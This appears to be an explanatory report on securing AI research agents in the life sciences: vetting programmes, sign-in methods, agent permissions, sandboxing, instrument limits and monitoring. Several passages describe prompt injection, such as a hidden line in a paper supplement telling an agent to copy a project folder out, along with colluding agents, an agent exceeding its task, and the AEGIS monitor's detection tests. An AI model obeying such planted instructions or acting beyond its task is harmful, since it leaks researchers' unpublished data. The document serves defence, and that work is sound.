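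Anthropic developed the Life Sciences Verification Program with the US government and had enrolled its first participants by September. With Mythos 5.2, life scientists can apply for themselves. Anthropic does not list criteria comparable to OpenAI's three principles on the product page, which makes it harder for a laboratory to judge its chances. Mythos users must also let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days by default to monitor for misuse. Some customers in its cybersecurity programme can keep an existing exemption for now, but Anthropic lists none for life scientists, who may have unpublished sequences to protect.

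The cybersecurity programme is also further along in matching permissions to the work. Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude* lists three levels: Defense Access, Red Team Access and Specialized Access. Applicants who come through another company's software can get only the first two. If the reports of standard and high-risk grants are right, the life-science programme has begun to do the same kind of matching.

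| Programme | Who can apply | What the applicant has to show | What approval brings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted Access for Biology Research (OpenAI) | Organisations | Identity, affiliation, authority to apply, a purpose that fits the institution | OpenAI's main models for approved biology work |
| GPT-Rosalind (OpenAI) | Eligible organisations, worldwide since September 2026 | Public benefit, governance, a secure environment for approved users | OpenAI's specialised life-science models |
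| Rosalind Biodefense (OpenAI) | Qualified teams worldwide with a defensive project | A credible plan, biosecurity and access controls, a way to share results | Free use of GPT-Rosalind through the API |
| Special Access Program (OpenAI) | Selected institutions with a service agreement | Biosafety and security controls, intended use | More detailed dual-use answers |
| Life Sciences Verification Program (Anthropic) | Life scientists; only US organisations had access in September 2026 | Professional work in the life sciences | Mythos models with safeguards for professional research |

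### Who gets left out?

NTI's framework for managed access offers a way to judge whether a provider's access rules are too strict. It sets the level of control according to the risk of the tool and the type of access. Querying a hosted model, for example, gives a user less access than having a copy of its weights. A low-risk tool might need no vetting, while a high-risk one could justify identity checks even for people who only query it. NTI also lists equity as a principle, which counts against excluding researchers merely because of their institution's size or country.

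Both companies' main programmes began in the United States. OpenAI offered GPT-Rosalind to US enterprise customers in April 2026 and opened it to eligible organisations elsewhere five months later. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reported that only selected US organisations could use Mythos 5.1. A company can reasonably start where it finds institutions easiest to check. OpenAI also accepted Biodefense applications worldwide from the start.

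But the delay matters in work on infectious disease, because the laboratory closest to an outbreak may be in a country where the provider does not yet offer access. OpenAI gave the Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations, an international body that funds vaccine development, access to GPT-Rosalind, and mentioned the current Ebola outbreak when it did so. This may well speed up a vaccine, but local scientists still depend on a partner abroad for access to the model.

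Some security controls need more people than a small laboratory has. A drug company can separate duties among its staff and appoint someone to watch for insider threats. In a laboratory of four people, that person will probably be the principal investigator, who may also use the agent most and have nobody supervising them. OpenAI's Biodefense programme is open to nonprofits and small companies, and its October scheme for academic laboratories helps with the cost, but neither solves the staffing problem.

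Providers tend to treat affiliation as evidence of legitimacy, so independent researchers have the least to offer as proof. The discounted plan in Anthropic's *Expanding support for scientists* is also limited to principal investigators or equivalent at academic or nonprofit institutions. Independent scientists can still use Claude at the ordinary price, so missing the discount harms them less than being refused biology access would. Someone who has left a university to start a company may have the same skills and purpose as before but much weaker evidence of them.

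Excluding researchers can also weaken security. Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes a researcher in an unsupported region who reached Claude through virtual infrastructure in the United States, using an automatically generated account. Anthropic also found requests from a platform that served many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. A provider that sees only an intermediary's account has trouble telling those users apart.

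Some users of such a platform may only want a tool that researchers in their country cannot buy. If they could apply under their own names, many might, leaving the provider fewer hidden users to investigate. This is a guess about behaviour, and allowing this would not make a weapons researcher any less dangerous, but it suggests that equity and security conflict less than they first appear to.

NTI's principle doesn't require providers to approve everyone. A laboratory without an insider-risk team could get short-term access for one project, or work under the supervision of a larger institution. The provider would have more to check for each user and probably earn less per user, which may explain why companies have started with large organisations.

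### Can an institution vouch for its own staff?

The *Know Your Scientist* proposal relies heavily on institutions and is modelled on the "know your customer" check, in which a bank confirms who is opening an account and then watches for transactions that don't fit what it knows about the customer. Its three tiers are layers of checking, not levels of access. Research institutions vouch for their own scientists, software screens the biological sequences that a tool produces, and the provider looks for behaviour that doesn't match the declared research.

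For the example laboratory, the university would first confirm that the postdoc works there and that her vaccine project is real. If she then asked the agent for a more stable version of a viral surface protein, sequence screening would probably flag the result, because a good design has to resemble the virus closely enough to train the immune system against it. A reviewer who saw only the sequence might block it, but the university's description of the project would explain why she needs it.

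Suppose that a month later she starts asking which changes to the protein would let the virus escape antibodies. This is further from her declared task, so the provider might want to ask about it. But it is also a normal question in vaccine research, because a vaccine is not much use if the virus can easily escape it. The provider can't tell from the sequence or the pattern of requests whether she means harm, so it again has to rely on what the university knows about her.

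A university knows things that a provider can't easily learn, such as whether a researcher has moved to another group or colleagues have complained about her. Its biosafety staff can also visit the laboratory. But the university has reasons not to report a researcher, since it could lose a grant, damage its reputation or get the whole group's access cut off.

Vetting is harder when the institution itself supports the dangerous work. An institute with a weapons programme would vouch for its own scientists, so a letter from an employer is limited evidence. The ties to military institutions in Anthropic's findings raise this concern, though they don't show that any institution ordered anything improper. Vouching protects well against an outsider who invents a job, partially against an employee acting alone, and very little against an employer with bad intentions.

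The comparison with banks is also imperfect because the law requires banks to check customers, and regulators can fine them when they fail. A university that vouches carelessly for a user of a hosted agent mainly risks its contract with the provider. OpenAI's indemnity clause adds a financial penalty only if misuse leads to a third-party claim. Institutional vouching would be more credible if the provider also heard from someone outside the research group with no stake in the project, such as a biosafety officer, and occasionally checked the university's list of users for accuracy.

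### Companies, governments or an outside reviewer

The US government made part of the decision about access for Anthropic in June 2026, when an export-control order on foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 interrupted access to both models. After the government lifted the controls, Anthropic restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations with the government's approval. Turner reported in *Anthropic Expands Life Sciences Push With Claude Science* that the company was preparing to bring Fable 5 back worldwide.

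A rule based on nationality suits laboratories poorly because research groups often include people from several countries. The order could have left some members of a project with access and others without it. Such a rule is also hard to apply to an online service. A provider that has never asked for passports does not know which of its users are foreign nationals, and it may have to cut off many people whom the order does not cover. Nationality also reveals little about intent, since a domestic researcher can misuse a valid account just as a foreign one can.

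Unlike companies, governments can draw on intelligence about weapons programmes, investigate people and prosecute them. In a democracy, courts and voters can also challenge their decisions. A laboratory that loses access under OpenAI's biology terms has much less recourse, because the company reserves the right to act in its sole discretion. Companies also have a commercial interest in approving customers, which may grow stronger when a competitor has looser rules.

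Companies, however, can see what people are doing with their models. Scripps News quotes Anthropic as arguing that providers will continue to gain "threat-relevant visibility" that even governments lack. That is a good reason for companies to share what they find with governments, but a weaker reason for them to decide alone who gets access, since they can watch for misuse no matter who admits the users.

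Anthropic's partnership with the US government on the life-science programme combines the two kinds of knowledge. A vaccine group in Europe might find it less reassuring, because the group's access to a research tool could depend on a foreign government that its members cannot vote for and whose decisions may have more to do with trade or diplomacy than with biosafety.

Microsoft has tried another arrangement on a smaller scale, placing sensitive material from a study with an independent non-profit, the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). Its researchers used AI to redesign toxins and other dangerous proteins on a computer, and found that the software DNA companies use to screen orders missed some of the redesigned versions. The team helped improve the software and published the study in 2025, but did not release all the data and code because that would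 have helped people evade the screening.

IBBIS divides that material into tiers by how hazardous it is. Applicants explain who they are, where they work and what they want to do with it. Biosecurity specialists review the request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use what they receive. IBBIS doesn't profit from approving applicants, and it isn't part of any one government.

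A serious weakness of the scheme is that IBBIS cannot take back a file once it has sent it, so control depends on the first decision and on the recipient keeping the agreement. A hosted agent would avoid this weakness because the model could stay on the provider's servers, and the provider could close an account in an emergency. An independent body could still judge the applicants, which would give a rejected laboratory someone other than the seller to appeal to.

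This would probably be fairer than leaving the decision to a company or a single government, but it would have to work on a much larger scale than IBBIS's control of access to the material from one study. A body that vetted users of a popular research agent would need enough specialists to handle applications from laboratories around the world. Someone would have to pay for them, and if the AI companies did, the body would need protection against pressure to approve their customers.

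## How does the service know that the person signing in is the approved researcher?

Whoever does the vetting, the result is an entry attached to an account. When the postdoc later sends a request, the service checks that the sender has presented the right credential and then applies the permissions in that entry. It doesn't recheck her passport or project, so vetting can't keep out someone else who signs in with her credential.

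Approval also makes an account more attractive to steal. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* reports a test in which safeguards stopped all 50 cyber operations attempted without special access, but none of the 50 attempted with Anthropic's Red Team Access. An account with relaxed biology safeguards would probably attract thieves for the same reason.

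Everyday sign-in relies on a credential because nobody would repeat the original identity check several times a day. Anthropic, for example, asks for a physical government document and a selfie, and rejects photocopies, student cards and employee badges. The provider also has to make sure that the credential belongs to the person it checked. If a thief already controls the postdoc's account when the approval arrives, the thief gets the new tier too.

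### Passwords, codes and passkeys

Anyone who learns a password can use it. The postdoc might type hers into a fake sign-in page, or use the same password on another website that later leaks it.

A one-time code makes a stolen password less useful. Typically, an app on the researcher's phone shares a secret with the service, and both use that secret and the current time to compute a short code that changes about every 30 seconds. The code isn't tied to the site where she types it. If she enters her password and code on a convincing copy of the agent's sign-in page, the fake page can pass both to the real service before the code expires. The service then accepts them and gives the attacker a session token. Any code that a person can read and retype has this weakness. Yubico, which has a commercial interest because it sells security keys, makes the same criticism of text-message codes and push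 notifications.

With a passkey, she has nothing to retype. When she registers, her device creates a pair of cryptographic keys and files them under the service's web address. The service gets the public key, and the private key stays with her. Each later sign-in has five steps:

1. The service sends a new random number, called a challenge.
2. Her browser passes the challenge to her device, along with the address of the page she has open.
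3. The device looks for a passkey filed under that address and asks for her fingerprint or PIN.
4. The device uses the private key to sign a message that covers the challenge and the address.
5. The service checks the signature with the public key, and checks that the address and challenge are the right ones.

The fake page can fetch a genuine challenge from the real service and forward it to her browser. But the browser supplies the fake page's address, and her device has no passkey for that address, so the process stops at step 3. If a faulty device signed anyway, the service would detect the wrong address at step 5. An old signature wouldn't work either, because the next sign-in has a different challenge. These checks work even if she doesn't notice a misspelt address.

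The protection disappears if the account still accepts a weaker sign-in method, because the fake page can prompt for that instead. OpenAI's Advanced Account Security, an optional setting for ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, therefore disables passwords and requires passkeys or hardware keys. According to Particle News, it also removes account recovery by email and text message, and OpenAI's support staff cannot restore access for someone who loses every key. The example laboratory could lose months of work with the agent that way, so a spare key in a locked drawer is a sensible precaution.

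OpenAI accepts both physical security keys and software passkeys. Software passkeys often synchronise between a person's devices through a cloud account, so someone who breaks into that account may be able to get the passkeys. An article from the FIDO Alliance, the industry body behind passkey standards, argues that credentials nobody can phish, copy or synchronise make compromised accounts harder to create and resell. A physical key meets those criteria better than a synchronised passkey.

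### Single sign-on, device checks and people who leave

The university can also handle the sign-in through single sign-on. The agent's service sends the postdoc's browser to the university's identity provider, the system that manages staff and student accounts. The identity provider checks her credential and returns a signed statement of who she is, and the service verifies the signature. TrueFoundry, a software vendor, notes that the institution's multi-factor authentication (MFA), which requires more than one kind of proof, then applies to Claude as well. If the university still accepts text-message codes, sign-in to the agent has that weakness too.

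Single sign-on also concentrates risk, because an intruder who controls the identity provider may be able to produce a valid statement for any researcher without using her passkey. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, says weaknesses in identity management have played a key role in several high-profile incidents. Teleport's *Harden your Cluster Against IdP Compromises* recommends using passkey-type authentication throughout an organisation's own systems as well. A provider of scientific agents could similarly ask for its own passkey before a risky action, such as adding a user.

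The main practical benefit is that when someone leaves, the university closes one account and the person can no longer sign in to any service that depends on it. This works only if there is no other way to sign in, and the setup guide *Learning Claude* advises organisations not to keep Google, Apple or emailed-link sign-in as a fallback.

Suppose a student leaves the vaccine group for a plant-genetics group in the same building. Her university account rightly stays open, and single sign-on still confirms who she is. Her access to the agent therefore has to depend on membership of the vaccine group, and someone in the group has to keep the membership list up to date.

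A device check also requires the researcher to sign in from an approved computer. The university might put a digital certificate on every laptop it manages and refuse sign-ins from machines without one. Managed laptops are also easier to keep free of malware, which matters because a malicious program can copy a session token after a valid passkey sign-in. Device checks may be harder for universities than for companies, because students bring their own laptops and the old computer beside a microscope often has one login for everyone. If the postdoc leaves the agent open on that shared computer, the next person to use it acts under her name.

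Shorter sessions reduce that risk and limit how long a copied token works, but they interrupt analyses that run overnight. In its instructions for running Claude on Google Cloud, Anthropic accounts for organisations that end sessions after a few hours. It also tells administrators to consider whether they need Google's audit logs to attribute actions to individual users. Researchers who get tired of signing in may be tempted to share one credential, and then the log cannot show which of them did what.

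### API keys and tokens

Shared credentials are usually API keys. A person's login session expires, but a traditional API key works from any computer until someone cancels it. Copies accumulate in scripts, notebooks and backup folders. If a student who wrote the group's analysis script leaves, the key in her copy will still work even if the university closes her account on her last day.

Programs that a researcher runs herself often don't need one. Claude Science uses OAuth, a standard that lets an application receive a token after the user signs in, without handling her password. Anthropic restricts this method to people with paid subscriptions.

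Scripts that run unattended need another way to sign in. Anthropic's *Secure access to the Claude Platform with Workload Identity Federation* describes replacing fixed keys with short-lived credentials that allow only certain actions. For example, a laboratory's script might run on a cloud server that already has an identity with the cloud company. The script presents signed proof of that identity, Anthropic checks it, and the script gets a temporary token. The laboratory then has no permanent Anthropic key to leak, although anyone who can run code on the server can still obtain a token.

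If a thief is equally likely to copy a credential at any point in its life, a stolen seven-day key works for another three and a half days on average, and a stolen one-hour token for another 30 minutes. The shorter lifetime is a large improvement, but 30 minutes may be enough to copy a project's unpublished sequences. A thief who still has access to where the laboratory keeps its credentials can also take the next one.

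Sender-bound tokens deal with copying more directly. The program must sign each request with a private key that it holds alongside the token. A thief with only the token can't produce the signature, so the service rejects the request. Passkeys use the same idea, but only at sign-in. The protection fails if an intruder controls the laboratory's machine, because the machine will sign the intruder's requests too. Short-lived tokens are not necessarily sender-bound, so a laboratory choosing a service should ask about both properties.

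### The rules in Anthropic's cybersecurity programme

Anthropic has made several of these measures a condition of access for security professionals. Its *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced three tiers of access on 6 October. From 15 December 2026, the lowest tier, Defense Access, requires phishing-resistant MFA and no longer allows static or long-lived API keys. Until then, users can use any form of MFA, but their keys must expire within seven days. The company's help page, *Cyber Verification Program*, confirms the December deadline.

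| Tier | Sign-in | API keys | Devices, network and staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Any MFA; phishing-resistant MFA from 15 December 2026 | Seven-day limit; no static or long-lived keys from 15 December 2026 | No listed requirement |
| Red Team Access | Phishing-resistant MFA, accounts on the organisation's own email domain | Seven-day replacement in the application checklist, none in the setup instructions | Organisation-controlled devices, outbound network controls, background checks |
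| Specialized Access | As for Red Team Access, plus single sign-on | As for Red Team Access | As for Red Team Access, plus managed devices with malware protection |

The instructions for the two higher tiers are not quite consistent about API keys. Perhaps the seven-day rule covers an organisation's keys in general, while the ban applies only to the workspace with special cyber access, but Anthropic does not explain the difference. Anthropic also lets existing members keep their current security terms for the models they already use, so some older accounts may have weaker sign-in after the December deadline.

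The help page asks applicants only to attest that their security controls are in place, although Help Net Security writes that they must provide proof. Anthropic can enforce some of the rules itself. For example, a workspace in its Console, the website where customers manage programmatic access, stays inactive until its settings meet the tier's requirements. Anthropic is much less able to tell whether an employer did a background check, so that requirement depends largely on the applicant's honesty.

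The limits on user numbers may prompt administrators to remove people who have left. Red Team Access allows up to 75 approved users and Specialized Access up to 25, and in the Console every administrator counts towards the total. If an organisation has too many users, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back within the limit. But a small quota could also lead colleagues to share an account.

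The cyber programme leaves Anthropic's biology safeguards in place at every tier, so none of this changes what the example laboratory can do with the agent. Anthropic does not appear to have published an equivalent sign-in rule for its Life Sciences Verification Program.

Help Net Security's *ChatGPT advanced account security adds passkeys and hardware keys* quotes OpenAI's requirement that, from 1 June 2026, individual members of Trusted Access for Cyber turn on Advanced Account Security to use the most capable and permissive models. But OpenAI describes the security controls it weighs for its Life Science Research Special Access Program only in general terms.

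There is no obvious reason for a biology account to have a weaker sign-in. The difference may be practical, since security teams are more likely to already have hardware keys and know how to replace API keys. The example laboratory could still adopt Anthropic's December rule voluntarily, which would probably take less work than applying for access did.

### Research tools on model-sharing sites

Many academic tools have no security team. A research group can publish a model as a small web application on a site such as Hugging Face, where anyone with a browser can use it. Gu, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Space is My Zone*, studied 972,546 public applications on Hugging Face, Replicate and ModelScope, using data from September 2024 to December 2025. They examined how the platforms worked, partly by deploying a test application, and then used an automated scanner to check the public applications'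 code and settings.

When a user signs in to Hugging Face or ModelScope, the main site stores a session cookie in their browser. Each application runs at a separate web address inside the main page, and the browser doesn't send it the cookie, so the platforms issue a second token for the application. Servers could check Hugging Face's tokens without looking up whether the permission still held. Gu and colleagues found that these tokens stayed valid when an application changed owner, so a token from before the transfer could open the new owner's private application. The departing student in the vaccine group poses much the same problem, because she was correctly identified when she got access and the mistake is failing to withdraw it when she leaves.

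The scanner also flagged 936 applications that may have exposed credentials in publicly readable logs, even though their developers had followed the platform's advice on storing secrets. Manual checks on a sample confirmed many of the leaks. A student in the example laboratory could easily make the same mistake by building a web page for the group's agent and storing the API key where the platform recommends. Replacing the key every week would not help much if each new key appeared in the same log.

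Other weaknesses could let an attacker bypass the sign-in. About 14% of the applications ran outdated components with known flaws that can let outsiders run their own code, and 27 contained backdoors, some for over a year. The platforms also did not properly separate different users' requests within the same application, though tests found no such failure between applications.

Most of these counts are of possible weaknesses, not confirmed break-ins. The study also covered AI applications of every kind, so it doesn't measure how often scientific tools have these problems. The researchers reported their findings to the platforms and developers, and Hugging Face paid them $2,369 in rewards.

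### Borrowed accounts and insiders

Suppose the example laboratory uses passkeys, managed laptops and short sessions, and has no API keys. As a favour to a former colleague, now in a country where the provider doesn't offer access, the postdoc signs in each morning and lets him use her session through a remote connection. Every check succeeds because her passkey and laptop are genuine. A physical key makes lending less convenient because she has to be there for each sign-in, but it doesn't stop her if she is willing. If the provider asked for a new selfie, she could take it and then hand over control.

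Some people do this on a larger scale. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic says it blocked AI use linked to biological weapons research*, the chikungunya grant request came through an intermediary platform that bypassed regional restrictions. Anthropic banned the accounts and worked with partners to take down the relay networks, but the operator later regained access with new identities and kept using resellers. Passkeys would not have prevented this, because the operator could have registered one for each new account.

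Contracts can at least forbid lending access. In the cyber programme, Anthropic can remove members who serve customers without its approval, and it does not yet accept applications for products that let customers prompt the model directly. Anthropic still has to detect violations, which a successful sign-in does not reveal.

If the postdoc herself decides to misuse the agent, she can sign in with her own credentials, and stronger authentication only makes the provider more certain that it is her. That helps in an investigation, because she would find it harder to claim that someone had stolen her password. With a shared API key, the provider might know only that the request came from someone with the laboratory's key.

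## What may the agent do on the researcher's behalf?

After the postdoc signs in and types a request, the agent may make hundreds of tool calls under her name. On many systems it can do everything she can. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from supercomputing centres. A user who belongs to three projects starts an agent to work on one of them, and the agent can read the files of all three because it runs under her account. The centre has checked who she is and what she may open, but nothing checks whether the agent's later actions still serve the task she gave it.

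The agent may follow instructions that did not come from the researcher. Her request and the files reach the model in one long input, and the model can't reliably tell an instruction from a passage that looks like one. Suppose she asks for a summary of twelve papers on a viral protein, and someone has added to one supplement an instruction to copy the project folder to an outside address. A person would find the line odd and ignore it, but the agent may treat it as part of the job.

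Her passkey can't prevent this kind of prompt injection, because it verifies only who opened the session, not who wrote the text that the agent reads. Li and colleagues call the result a "hijacked authorized agent". The attacker doesn't need to steal a password or gain extra permissions, and the access log shows only the postdoc's account opening files that it is allowed to open.

An attacker can leave such instructions in many places on a shared research computer. Li and colleagues mention the header of an astronomy image, a temporary folder shared by several users' jobs, and a compromised tool that returns instructions along with its results. One hijacked agent can also leave data in a shared folder for another to send out, so that neither looks suspicious alone.

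Filters catch some injections, and models differ in how often they follow the injected instructions. The measures below limit what the agent can do when an injection succeeds. They also help when the agent exceeds its task without being attacked, as OpenAI's agent did with the Medicare portal.

### A separate identity for the agent

If the agent uses the postdoc's own account, the university can't give it fewer permissions than she has, and the log doesn't show which actions were hers and which were the agent's. If the agent has its own identity, the university can limit its permissions or cut it off without locking her out, and the log can record that a particular agent acted for her.

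The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is considering a project on how to use existing standards to identify AI agents and authorize their actions. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe the idea in a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. They want access systems to distinguish agents from people, link each agent to the user it acts for, and record each agent's actions under its own identity.

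Much of the paper consists of questions. Booth and colleagues ask whether an agent's identity should last for one task or stay fixed, how an agent can prove its authority for a specific action, and how to apply least privilege when nobody can fully predict what an agent will need. Least privilege is especially hard to apply in research, where an agent may discover halfway through a project that it needs a database nobody had thought of.

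The first phase would cover organisations' own agents and leave out external agents from untrusted sources. A commercial hosted agent doesn't clearly belong to either group, since the university chose it but doesn't run it.

NIST still seems some way from issuing practical guidance. Its cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has published a summary of the comments on the paper but is still collecting more, and it has not yet released a draft project description. The centre's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, uses "SI", for super intelligence, where the paper has "AI". The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026), the listing for a November conference session. In a post about the responses, NIST says that many of the problems have troubled identity systems for decades and advises developers to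 build on existing standards.

### Permission for one task

One such standard is OAuth, which Claude Science already uses for sign-in. A person can also use it to give an agent limited permission. Booth and colleagues describe OAuth as the primary method for authorising agents in the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way for agents to find and use outside tools. A related standard, OpenID Connect, handles authentication.

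If the example laboratory offered its structure-prediction program as an MCP tool, the exchange would go roughly like this:

1. The harness contacts the tool's server, which refuses the call and points it to the university's authorisation service.
2. The postdoc signs in there with her passkey and sees what the agent is asking to do.
3. If she agrees, the service gives the harness a token that lists the permitted actions, known as scopes, along with the server that the token is for and the time it expires.
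4. The harness attaches the token to each tool call. The model never needs to see it, so an injected instruction can't make the model reveal it.
5. The server checks the token's signature, expiry time and scopes before it runs anything.

The token might last for the two days the job needs. After that, the harness shouldn't be able to renew it unless the researcher approves it again, or permission for one task gradually becomes permanent.

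Scopes are often broad. "Run structure predictions" doesn't limit which proteins the agent may model or how many times, and "read files" might cover every folder the researcher can open. A laboratory can narrow the scopes, but then she has to read a longer list at step 2, and people who see such lists every day tend to approve them without reading.

Dividing work between several agents can also narrow each agent's permissions. *Strategies for Deploying AI Agents in Production at Scientific User Facilities* (Du, Yin and colleagues, 2026) describes an assistant for analysing crystal measurements at the Advanced Photon Source, an X-ray research facility at Argonne National Laboratory. The assistant has 60 tools, but a simple keyword-based program sends each request to one of five specialist agents, which is given only the tools for its own work. The agent that moves motors, for example, has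 no tool for overwriting files. This separation works only if agents can't lend each other permissions, so Du and colleagues recommend that handing over a task should never expand what the receiving agent may do.

### Isolation and approved destinations

A token limits what the agent can ask of other services, but many scientific agents also write and run their own code. Du and colleagues recommend running that code under a separate account with no special privileges, in an environment that contains only what the job needs. The agent can read the experiment's input files but not change them, and can write only to designated folders. Passwords and keys stay inside the tools that use them.

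The environment also allows network connections only to approved services. If the postdoc's agent follows the hidden line in the supplement and tries to copy the folder to an unknown address, the environment blocks the connection.

Approved connections can still leak data. Li and colleagues point out that an agent has to stay in contact with its model, and that the centre's filters can't check prompts for unpublished results because this traffic is encrypted. An attacker would still need a way to collect the data at the other end, which makes this route harder than sending a file straight to their own server. Free-text searches of a public database pose a similar risk, because a search can contain a protein sequence.

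An approved service may also have connections of its own, as the package server did in OpenAI's July test.

### Limits in the instrument's own software

Isolation can't protect an instrument that the agent has permission to use. The model would usually follow a laboratory instruction such as "never heat the samples above 95 °C", but Du and colleagues argue that this is not a safety limit, because the model may misread or misapply it. They want facilities to treat the agent as a "fallible operator" and put the limit somewhere the model's behaviour can't affect.

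At an X-ray instrument, the limits include how far and how fast motors may move, how long a sample may stay in the beam, and which combinations of settings are forbidden. Du and colleagues propose enforcing these limits in the equipment's built-in software or its control system where possible, and otherwise in the code of the tool that the agent calls. A request outside the permitted range then fails before it reaches the hardware. A separate gateway between the agent's computer and the control system can make all settings read-only except the few that a job needs to change. Because the gateway runs independently, rewriting the agent's code doesn't remove the restriction.

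A facility can also limit what the agent does by giving it a single command that takes an image at a given position, instead of letting it operate motors, shutters and detectors one at a time. In one session at the Advanced Photon Source, a user asked for a fine scan around the centre of a boundary visible in earlier images. The agent worked out the coordinates and made one call, and a fixed program carried out the scan. The agent could still have chosen the wrong place, but it could not have put the steps in a dangerous order.

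Two users can interfere with each other even when both stay within the limits. For example, the agent might move the sample while a colleague's script is halfway through a measurement. Du and colleagues therefore recommend one lock for each instrument, shared by everything that can control it, including agents, ordinary control screens, notebooks and automated scripts. Only the holder of the lock can change anything. The lock records who holds it, expires if the holder's program crashes, and lets a human operator take over.

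The facility already has a partial version of this lock. Many of its instruments use a program called the Bluesky Queue Server, which carries out one operation at a time. When an agent requests a reading, the server handles the request in the background, so the agent can check a detector while a scan is running. The server refuses requests to change a setting until the scan ends, because they need the same single slot as the scan. But the server tracks only requests that pass through it. It can't detect an operator moving a motor by hand or another program communicating directly with the hardware, so a lock that covers every route remains a recommendation.

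The facility's particle accelerator is harder to divide. It has one control system with a few million channels, and every X-ray instrument depends on it. Most agent access is read-only, and agents can write only to approved channels within set limits. No mechanism yet resolves conflicts between two agents that try to use the same subsystem. Du and colleagues consider this acceptable while write access is this restricted, but they expect to need such a mechanism as agents gain autonomy.

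Their recommendations come from working deployments, which is good evidence that a busy facility can operate with such controls. They don't report attacking the controls or measuring their failure rate.

### Approval before irreversible steps

Some actions are within every limit but still deserve a second look, such as using up the last of a sample. Du and colleagues recommend that a person confirm any action that the laboratory can't undo and any change to data on the host computer. Each approval should apply to one target and one proposed change, and the software should check the approval again just before acting. Otherwise, the postdoc might approve an order for ten DNA sequences and the agent might replace one of them before sending the order. An agent's memory of an earlier approval shouldn't count as approval.

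The software that asks for approval is often separate from the software that acts. The tool that connects agents to the Queue Server has no approval step. Its developers deliberately left approval to the harness because the operator works there. But two of the tool's commands take effect immediately, so with a harness that doesn't ask for approval, the agent can move equipment without anyone reviewing the action. A laboratory can test for this by having a new agent attempt a harmless change and checking whether an approval request appears.

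### Anthropic's standard for laboratory equipment

Most university laboratories don't have engineers who can write such controls for every machine. Anthropic's Model Hardware Standard could make the work easier. Fortune's *Anthropic makes first move into physical AI with universal standard for scientists* (2026) reported that the standard became available to a first group of laboratories and manufacturers on 27 August 2026.

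The standard gives each device a driver, software that translates simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature" into instructions the device understands. According to Anthropic's *Model Hardware Standard research preview*, users can also describe the device in ordinary language, including facts missing from its code, such as the weight of a robot arm. The driver uses this to produce a reference file on what the device measures, what an agent can adjust and which safety limits apply. The Next Web's *Anthropic tests a new standard for Claude* gives the example of a manufacturer restricting the speeds and angles at which an AI may move a heavy arm.

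This could move safety knowledge from paper manuals into software. But if the description a limit comes from is wrong, the limit will be wrong too. A student who types 95 °C instead of 59 °C, for example, creates a limit that allows the damage it was meant to prevent. For anything hazardous, the laboratory should probably start from the manufacturer's figures and have a second person check them.

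Agents can control a device through MCP, typed commands or code files, so the same limits have to apply to all three. Anthropic's announcement doesn't explain which component enforces those limits. When a script runs too quickly for a researcher to approve each movement, the researcher has to review it beforehand. In one test, Claude adjusted a laser, watched the result through a camera and repeated this until it understood the setup, then wrote a script that aligned the laser in a single command.

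The early results mostly concern speed and reliability. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University ran dose-response experiments about three times faster than before. QuEra, a quantum-computing company, had an agent develop a controller that restores a laser's precise frequency without human help 99.3% of the time. Anthropic also reports that scientists at the biotechnology company Genentech had to guide Claude to recognise that errors came from foam in the samples, not a software bug. An agent that misunderstands a physical problem may keep sending permitted commands that make it worse. Anthropic is building further safety evaluations with its partners before it makes the standard open source.

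### Watching an agent on a supercomputer

Li and colleagues' own defence, AEGIS, continuously compares what an agent does with what its task should require. They call this behavioural attestation because the signed evidence describes the agent's actions rather than a machine's software.

Each job starts with a profile that lists the folders the agent may read, the addresses it may contact, the tools it may use, how much data it may send and whether it may share files with other agents. The user can write the profile, choose a template or have a language model draft one from the task description. AEGIS signs the profile and ties it to the job's number, so an attacker can't substitute a looser one.

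While the job runs, a monitor in each machine's operating system records when the agent opens files, makes connections or starts programs. Once a second, it sends a signed summary to a central verifier, which compares the summary with the profile. The verifier also looks for links between agents, such as one writing a file that another soon reads. For a minor violation, AEGIS slows the job. For more serious violations, it cuts off the agent's access to shared files or pauses the job. For the worst, it ends the job and revokes the credentials.

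Li and colleagues tested AEGIS on one 256-core machine with four attacks: instructions in shared data, instructions in a shared temporary folder, a compromised tool, and two agents working together. They ran each attack three times, and AEGIS detected the attack in all 12 runs. Detection typically took half a second, which is to be expected because they started each attack midway between two summaries. The verifier used less than 0.055% of the machine's processor time.

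Before detection, the attacks typically sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. A protein sequence needs only one byte per amino acid, so 519 bytes could hold the sequence of a protein about 500 amino acids long. One such sequence may be a vaccine group's most valuable secret. A real attacker with a fast connection could also send far more in half a second than these test attacks did.

More frequent summaries shorten the delay at some cost:

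| Time between summaries | Typical time to detection | Verifier's share of processor time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 0.05 seconds | 0.439% |
| 1 second | 0.5 seconds | 0.039% |
| 10 seconds | 5 seconds | 0.0039% |

The monitor adds more overhead than the verifier. It increased running time by 24% in stress tests that only opened files and by 28% in tests that only read them. Real jobs also spend time calculating, so they should slow down much less. In simulations of mixed work, the total overhead was 1.1% with 10 agents and 4.0% with 500.

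Li and colleagues also replayed the four attacks against other defences. A filter for leaked data, a file-access audit and a strict sandbox each caught two, and software that analysed each agent's behaviour separately caught none. AEGIS caught all four, but its developers had chosen the attacks and knew what the profiles had to cover. When they switched off any one of its four specialised checks, the matching attack got through. The check for known injection phrases is off by default, and without it the simulated system missed the compromised tool.

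A false alarm that pauses a simulation overnight might waste a group's turn on the machine. AEGIS raised no false alarms in six simulated workflows with 42 legitimate actions. That is encouraging, but a system that wrongly flagged one legitimate action in 20 would still have about a one-in-nine chance of raising none in a test of that size.

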